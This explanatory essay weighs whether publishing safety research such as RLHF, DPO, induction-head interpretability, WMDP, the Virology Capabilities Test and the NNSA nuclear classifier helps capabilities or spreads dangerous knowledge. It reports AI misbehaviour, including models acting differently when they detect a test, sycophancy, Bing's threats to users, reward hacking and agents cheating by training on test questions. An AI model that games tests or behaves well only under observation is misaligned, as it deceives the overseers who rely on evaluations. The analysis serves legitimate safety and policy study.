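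OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, much as it had trained InstructGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### How the method spread

The InstructGPT paper gave other developers most of what they needed to repeat the work, including the formulas, the size of each dataset, and how OpenAI chose and instructed its contractors. It did not give them GPT-3 or the contractors' answers. A competitor still had to collect its own comparisons and get the reinforcement learning to work, which takes practice. OpenAI's researchers found that training their largest reward models could be unstable.

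Preference training became easier to share, whereas American engineers made nuclear locks harder to share as they improved them. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the trade-off between reward and drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this trade-off has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

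Anyone who knows the probabilities can run this equation backwards to find the scores. The rescaling factor is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another:

a − b = β × (ln R(A) − ln R(B))

R is an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. In the example above, A's probability rose from 50% to 88% and B's fell to 12%. With β at 0.5, the formula gives a difference of 1, which again means a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until the predictions fit people's choices.

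Rafailov and colleagues present this simplicity as a benefit, writing that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier to training more language models from human preferences". To someone worried about proliferation, a lower barrier is also a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues were less sure how well DPO works on unfamiliar inputs, and they left that question to later research.

Other developers adopted both methods quickly. Meta used RLHF to train Llama 2-Chat and released the model's weights, its trained parameters, in 2023. In China, Alibaba reported using RLHF for its first Qwen chat models the same year. In January 2024, about seven months after the DPO paper appeared, DeepSeek reported using DPO for its first chat models. Open-weight models spread the benefits further, because anyone who downloads one gets the results of preference training without doing it themselves. By 2025 both methods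 were standard material in textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

Preference training is now one stage among several. Leading developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. Human preferences remain useful for qualities that a computer can't easily check, such as tone and helpfulness. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes RLHF in post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and credits advances in post-training with major gains in safety, but also in reasoning and tool use.

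### The dispute over publication

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended his work eight weeks after ChatGPT's release in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argues that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people evaluating what a system does and training it towards actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't judge every consequence of an action, and a system might behave well only until it can do serious damage. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that even a simple version would need too much human effort. He wanted to show that it was practical, so that others would study how it fails and build better methods on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

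Christiano also thought the work had done little to speed up dangerous AI. In his view, RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' income, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. The companies would have adopted it anyway once it became important. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress more abrupt when they found out. In a later footnote, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

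Some critics doubted the benefit because a model that learns to please raters may learn to produce answers that only look good, and developers may then believe they have solved a problem they have only hidden. Christiano accepted that such answers exist, but replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the underlying problem, and that if RLHF were not available, companies would hide the problem with cruder fixes.

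The sharpest exchange was about ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the online forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, with the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He believed a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

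Two comparisons are relevant to this disagreement, but neither settles it. In 2022 OpenAI offered two related models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and trained only the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference in quality modest. Other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, and that text-davinci-002 had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added, because both models had benefited from human ratings.

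In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. He relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the imitation training badly.

Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both figures are guesses about the effect of a product launch. OpenAI could have launched the same chatbot without publishing how it worked. Competitors would still have seen the demand, but they would have had to work out the training method themselves. The harm from publishing RLHF depends on how long that would have taken.

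Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human feedback dating back to 2009. Ouyang and colleagues cite other researchers who had used human feedback for dialogue, translation and story writing. Google had also taught models to follow instructions without human comparisons, by training them on a large collection of standard language tasks. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 in a similar way, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to that version's 78% of the time. So the basic idea was public before 2017, and by 2022 other developers were working on the same problem with a less effective method.

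Habryka thought that this did not make RLHF inevitable. He pointed out that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and former OpenAI staff had founded it. DeepMind is a partial exception, because in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early RLHF work on language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped build Sparrow. Neither case shows how soon people with no connection to OpenAI's team would have adopted the method. It might have taken them months or years.

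Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. That answers the dilemma, but starting earlier also brings forward the commercial gains along with the safety research.

The benefit therefore depends on how well safety researchers used the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and related methods to show interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something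 else in the meantime.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a safety method that raises the same question. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that search for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Each run deals with one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research and propose training methods. A monitor checks their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agents then train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scores the result. They share their scores on a forum and try again, for up to 48 hours.

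The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result is closed by training. If a method raises a model's share of honest answers from 60% to 90%, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success and ignores what the user wants. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

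The agents beat the proposals of 28 human safety researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also relied heavily on published human work. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

A second experiment tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The version that Anthropic released had closed 72%. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and the open model Tülu 3 was trained on about 300,000 preference pairs. However, the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some safety training, and the experiment covered only ten faults.

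In August, Anthropic released the software that organizes the agents so that other developers could use it to align their own models. Users have to supply a capable AI model to do the research, but they get the complete procedure and the tests. Anthropic had published the code of an earlier system in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes that system, in which agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

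Very little in this procedure is specific to safety. The agents try to raise a score, and a developer could replace the honesty score with a mathematics score. Chen and colleagues test general capabilities only to reject methods that make a model significantly worse at them, so a method that made the model much better would pass. Some of what they learned about organizing agents might also help with other goals. For example, the agents closed 23% of the sycophancy gap with the forum and 17% without it. The monitor would be useful to capability researchers too, because Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheat by training a model on the test questions.

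It is less clear that publication gave capability researchers much they lacked. Rank and colleagues had described a similar loop five months earlier, in March 2026. They gave agents ten hours on one chip to raise a small model's score on a test of mathematics, programming or another skill. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions the models' makers had tuned. By November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) listed several systems that improve on such results and added a way to train agents for this work. The capability version was therefore already public, whereas with RLHF, safety researchers had developed the method before companies found it profitable.

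The need for a strong model to run the agents is also a weak barrier. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares several agents that post-train the same small Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's agents, raised the Qwen model's average score from 4.5% to 30.8%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raised it to 30.3%.

Outside researchers doubt that agents can yet do research without a clear score to guide them. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* cites a study co-authored by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which agents gave up on promising ideas too early, though the study assessed only two papers. The need for a clear score may hold back safety research more than capability research. A developer can check a mathematics answer in seconds, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI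 system has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers.

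## Research into how models work inside: does publishing it help build stronger ones?

Preference training makes a model produce answers that people like, but it doesn't reveal how the model arrives at them. A model that answers honestly only when a question looks like a test would give the same test answers as one that is always honest, but it could cause an accident after release. Interpretability researchers hope to tell the two apart by examining the network itself.

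Neural networks are hard to understand because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of components that together do a recognizable job. They check a suspected circuit by switching parts of it off.

The worry about publishing a finding on how models work inside is that an engineer who reads it will design a better model. Unlike RLHF, the finding doesn't improve a model by itself. The usual example is the induction head, a circuit that Anthropic researchers described in detail in March 2022. Two model designs, H3 and Hyena, followed within a year.

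### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, components called attention heads compare each token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match best. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

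An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer of the network. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so in the phrase "cat sat", "sat" carries the record "cat". When the model reaches a second "cat", the induction head finds the token with that record, "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works even for random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the phrase having appeared in training.

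Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability by comparing prediction error at the 500th token with error at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, and in those with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary.

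They had safety reasons for studying this. In-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt, and a dangerous behaviour might emerge during training as suddenly as this ability did.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. When the researchers switched off every induction head, the two smaller models did no better than chance on an artificial prediction task, and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Predicting ordinary language may depend less on these heads than the artificial task did.

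### What H3 and Hyena borrowed

Attention is expensive for long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text twice as long needs four times as many. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it with each token:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

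Training fixes the values of A, B, C and D, which stay the same for every token. In 2022 these models were still worse than transformers at predicting language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to look for the reason. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage accuracy of small two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space designs.

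| Method | Induction head task | Associative recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass these tests. It joins two state space components by multiplication:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input. In the example, the short memory still holds "a" when "2" arrives, so the first multiplication stores "2" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the "2". An induction head also relies on a record of the preceding token and a later match.

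Interpretability was only one of H3's sources. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Olsson and colleagues gave them a reason to think such small tasks matter for language.

The new layer improved language prediction, measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a collection of web text, a transformer with about 125 million parameters reached 20.6, H3 reached 21.0, and the better of the two older state space designs reached 24.0. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. But a similar hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, which did very poorly on the induction head test, reached 19.8. It seems that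 two attention layers can do most of the recalling, and the H3 layer then adds little.

Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a big public text collection, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters produced text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. The speed comes from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone applied interpretability to them.

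*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Guest and Williams cite, relies on interpretability more openly. It describes its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and makes the recall tasks harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. It also identifies three properties of attention that a replacement should share: its operation should depend on the input, its number of parameters shouldn't grow with text length, and it should be able to connect any two tokens, however far apart. Hyena gets these properties by alternating multiplications with long convolutions, which combine each token with a weighted sum of all the earlier ones. H3 is a special case of this design.

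With 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation. The saving was close to zero for a smaller pair of models. Hyena's layer ran 100 times as fast as highly optimized attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but slower on sequences below about 4,000. The language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters.

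The small test tasks may have been more useful to other engineers than the design itself. Designs that did well on them also did well on real text, so an engineer could reject a poor idea before paying for a full training run.

### From H3 to today's large models

Neither design became standard. Tri Dao, who had worked on both, and Albert Gu presented a successor in *Mamba* (2023). Mamba updates its state based on the current token, so it can keep some tokens and drop others. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap between state space models and attention, but says Mamba's approach replaced H3's fixed construction a year later. On a task that requires copying scattered tokens and skipping the rest, H3 scored 57%, Hyena 30% and Mamba 99.8%. Putting Mamba's inner layer into the H3 design raised its score to 99.7%.

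Gu and Dao kept the induction head task as a test. They trained small models on sequences of 256 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to a million. They also found that H3 and Hyena performed about equally well, contrary to what Poli and colleagues had reported.

Several large models now use layers of this general kind. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models with up to 397 billion parameters. The largest version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines 54 Mamba-2 layers with 10 attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has one full attention layer after every three linear attention layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear also replaces most of its attention layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inventories 59 model releases and finds hybrids increasingly common. However, some of the strongest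 open-weight models still use designs that can retrieve individual earlier tokens, as attention does.

Research on induction heads thus contributed only indirectly to Nemotron-H, and engineers added ideas from elsewhere at every step. The connection to Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear is even weaker, because their more efficient layers come mainly from research on linear attention. The example therefore gives somewhat weaker support to RAND's claim that interpretability has "in a few cases" inspired efficient designs that could help Chinese developers. Chinese companies do use efficient designs, but they could probably have built them without the research on induction heads.

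Closed models are harder to assess because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their architectures. Tan and colleagues mark these architectures as undisclosed instead of guessing.

### The dispute over publishing

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) report that induction heads were a core motivation for two recent capability papers, as the researchers involved confirmed. But Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They concluded that no general rule about publishing would work. In their view, a researcher with a fundamental insight into neural networks should first show it to a few trusted people, while one who has found another circuit of a familiar kind can publish it.

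They are cautious partly because they expect a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

One commenter replied that publishing must help interpretability more because so few people work on it and so many work on capabilities, but this depends on how useful a finding is to each group. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities. If a paper makes the first group 10% more productive, that is like adding ten interpretability researchers. If it also makes the second group 0.01% more productive, that is like adding one capabilities researcher, but if it makes them 1% more productive, that is like adding 100.

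Many participants thought interpretability research contributed almost nothing to capabilities, because it was too far from practice to help anyone build models. A contributor who signed as Lucius agreed, but did not find this reassuring. He thought the research had hardly helped either capabilities or safety, because researchers still understood so little. In his view, detecting deception would require enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and anyone who understood that much could also build far stronger models. He doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would help only safety. If he is right, interpretability will start to help capabilities at about the same time it becomes useful for safety.

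Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who studied induction heads, also expected good interpretability to help both safety and capabilities, but thought the safety benefits were worth it. He wanted a large, thriving field and opposed secrecy. He thought most research that would do direct harm if published was not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, made a similar point and added that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse.

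Publication also lets outsiders check the results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. If the first team had shown its results only to a trusted circle, others might never have noticed the conflict. Such errors can cause accidents, because a developer might trust a wrong explanation of how a dangerous model works and release it.

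The blogger 1a3orn, whom one commenter quoted, made a related argument that software for examining models improves when thousands of people use it, complain and make small changes. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, in return, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did. Few others in the debate said so plainly how much proliferation they would accept for a given gain in safety.

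Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of caution, wanted a large community whose members would share findings with each other, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He admitted that this would take "magic coordination powers". James Payor, another participant, admired Anthropic's work on circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired improvements to architectures, such as Hyena.

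A closed community would be difficult to run if it included the most important researchers. Anthropic was then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, according to one commenter, but it also builds some of the most capable models, so its interpretability researchers would have to keep their findings from their own colleagues.

### What laboratories have published since

The field has remained fairly open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source software for tracing circuits in open-weight models, so outsiders could use its methods.

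Withholding software of this kind would not have prevented H3, because Fu and colleagues needed only a description of what induction heads do. They built their own tests and layer. The United States could safely share the concept of nuclear locks and had reason to protect the details, but in interpretability the concept may be the part that helps a competitor most.

It is harder to find out what laboratories hold back. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI for competitive reasons. A company that improves its own model with an interpretability finding has the same reasons not to publish it.

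Some researchers now advertise the gains in capability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several cases where he thinks understanding a network led to a better one. They include H3; BASED, another efficient language model design; and register tokens, extra blank inputs that image models can use to store information. He also credits studies of attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning, with contributing to "numerous fundamental improvements".

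Attention sinks are the clearest link between interpretability research and a leading company's models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a learned setting that lets an attention head ignore every token, and OpenAI's documentation compares this setting to attention sinks. That doesn't show how much the setting improved the models. Potts also defines interpretability broadly enough to include engineers' informal analysis, much of which had no connection to safety.

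The evidence that publishing safety-motivated interpretability makes models stronger is therefore limited to a few documented transfers, with modest gains in small models. An unknown number of other transfers have gone unreported. Citations can overstate or understate the influence of a finding, because researchers may cite it as the inspiration for a design they would have tried anyway, or use it without mentioning it. H3 does show that a safety team's finding can contribute to a new architecture in under ten months.

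The evidence that interpretability prevents accidents was also thin when Potts wrote in August 2025, and he could not name a success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts advised the field to improve models in more concrete ways and to "diversify away from AI safety".

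A month later, Anthropic described a use much closer to the original hope. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with detecting a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on detecting the test.

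## Tests and filters whose details contain dangerous knowledge

AI developers test their models for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. They also use filters to keep that knowledge out of the models or their answers. These tools guard mainly against misuse, whereas researchers developed preference training and much of interpretability with accidents in mind. Sharing them also carries a different risk. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons doesn't make any model more useful or efficient, so it has almost no capability externality. But its writers have to work out what a weapon-maker would need to know, and anyone who gets a full copy gets what they worked out.

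A test is also easier to share in part than a training method such as RLHF. Its creators can publish the design and withhold the questions, or replace the dangerous questions with related harmless ones. But the test may then be less accurate, or fewer people may be able to check it.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how much a model could help someone do serious harm. Evaluators usually begin with a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take. They write questions or tasks for those steps, give them to the model, and compare its results with a standard such as human experts' scores. The simplest evaluations are multiple-choice tests that a computer can mark. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model with people who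 don't.

Test results can change how a company releases a model. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain weapons of mass destruction.

The methods that evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability can be more sensitive than the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluations harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification or shared protocols, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators use this prompt, and some developers have built it into their reasoning models' standing instructions. A rival that learned a better trick of this kind could use it the same day, on any task.

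A developer who wants a model that is good at cyberattacks can also use a reliable test of that skill to build one. It can train several versions, keep the one with the highest score and start again from there. The developer doesn't need to understand the questions, and the test doesn't need to contain the answers. RAND's worry that a developer could train a model directly on the test exercises applies more to some formats than to others. A few thousand multiple-choice questions are very little text for training a model. Realistic hacking exercises with automatic scoring are probably much more useful, because a model can attempt the same exercise thousands of times and learn from each score.

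Guest and Williams point out that outsiders who hear a company has started red teaming for a certain danger may conclude that its models are close to posing that danger. A detailed description of how the company audits its models for misuse might also expose facts about their architecture or training data.

### WMDP, a public test made of proxies

In early 2024, most tests of this kind were private and each company used its own. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this held back research on reducing misuse, because outsiders could not measure whether their methods worked. They published a test that anyone could download, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 were on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

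A proxy question asks about something close to dangerous knowledge, but not about the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, such as what a cell does, which they wanted models to keep. The highest is knowledge that would directly help an attacker, which they did not want to print. Their questions cover the middle level, made up of topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of something worse. A model that knows nothing at the middle level probably can't help with the highest level either. But a model that answers every question correctly may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

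The consortium that wrote the test had several checks to keep sensitive material out of it. At least two experts from different organizations reviewed each question for quality, and the team immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more experts judged every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication complied with American export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. The team also deliberately added little to its threat model about some of the most sensitive stages of an attack.

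During this process the team removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information, and kept them as a private test. To check whether the harmless questions could stand in for the dangerous ones, Li and colleagues gave two open models both the public biology questions and the private ones. Each model scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers removed much of its knowledge of the subject, so the public questions were a good proxy for these two models. Other researchers can't check this result because they can't see the private set.

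The method for removing knowledge, which Li and colleagues call RMU or CUT, is an example of machine unlearning: further training that makes a model lose something it has learned. It works on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network as it reads a text. The researchers need one collection of text on the dangerous subject and another of ordinary text. Training then reduces the sum of two errors:

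forget error = average of (new activation − c × u)², over the dangerous text

retain error = average of (new activation − original activation)², over the ordinary text

total error = forget error + α × retain error

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets how far the activations move in that direction, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The first error pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards meaningless noise, and the second keeps its activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

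On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, the method lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost a good deal of its knowledge of closely related subjects, introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try the method on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also acknowledge that it does not stop someone who has a model's weights from teaching the knowledge back to it.

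Publishing the test let outsiders improve it. In April 2024, after suggestions from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the team removed some biology questions because they had too little dual-use potential, according to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms. The reviewers had apparently been so careful that some questions no longer measured dangerous knowledge. The team also cut some cybersecurity questions because they were too long. The current version has 3,668 questions. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a library of tests supported by the British government, explains how to run it with a few commands.

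Later users found a different fault. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing the longest answer to each biology question gives a score of 46%. A model can therefore look knowledgeable when it has only learned how people write multiple-choice tests. Because O'Brien and colleagues had the questions, they could build two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone, leaving 868. The other uses 1,076 questions and has the model judge each answer separately, so that it can't compare them.

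### The Virology Capabilities Test

A proxy test does not directly measure the ability people fear. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to measuring it. Its 322 questions pose problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses, and many include an image. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

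Götting and colleagues published the scores and explained how they made the test, but did not put the questions on the open internet. Much of the test covers tacit knowledge, which virologists usually pick up from colleagues at the bench. Testing it requires writing some of it down. In the nuclear cases, the need for personal contact slowed the spread of such knowledge, and a published answer key would remove part of that obstacle. WMDP's biology questions also cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment, but its makers removed the questions that experts considered sensitive.

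Secrecy also keeps a test valid for longer. When questions appear online, developers may train on them by accident, which raises scores without any gain in ability. But only approved users can check a private test for mistakes like the one with the longest answers, so a developer without access has to decide how much to trust the scores.

### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't easily write a good test for nuclear weapons knowledge, because governments classify the most relevant facts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, already had those facts, so Anthropic began working with it in April 2024.

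At first, NNSA staff tested the models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Because the agency's experts ran the tests, they didn't have to tell the company what they were looking for.

After a year, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless. To do this, Anthropic had to learn something about what the NNSA looks for. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic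 did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, Anthropic revised it, and they repeated the cycle.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the harmful prompts it missed, which were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still flag none of those 80 about one time in 20.

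Such an error rate would matter because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then out of 100,000 conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be dangerous. When Anthropic used the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

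Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. It called the partnership a blueprint that any developer could use to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company would presumably learn the procedure from Anthropic and turn to the agency for the sensitive part. This protects the indicators well but limits who can benefit. The NNSA is unlikely to spend a year testing models for a Chinese company, though a Chinese model that revealed weapons knowledge would be dangerous to Americans too.

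Later work by the Frontier Model Forum suggests that other companies can't simply copy Anthropic's weapons classifier. The Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) reported on threats to civilian nuclear materials and facilities, which the classifier does not directly address. It found that AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones, and that companies were unsure which safeguards to build because nuclear information is sensitive.

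### Deep Ignorance

A classifier on conversations protects only a model that its developer runs as a service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out or retrain the model. Attackers have consistently undone earlier safeguards with a few hundred training steps or fewer, according to O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. The team tried to prevent this by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

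Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every training document for words on a blocklist. To make the list, the researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that WMDP's creators had collected. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples to separate worrying material from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

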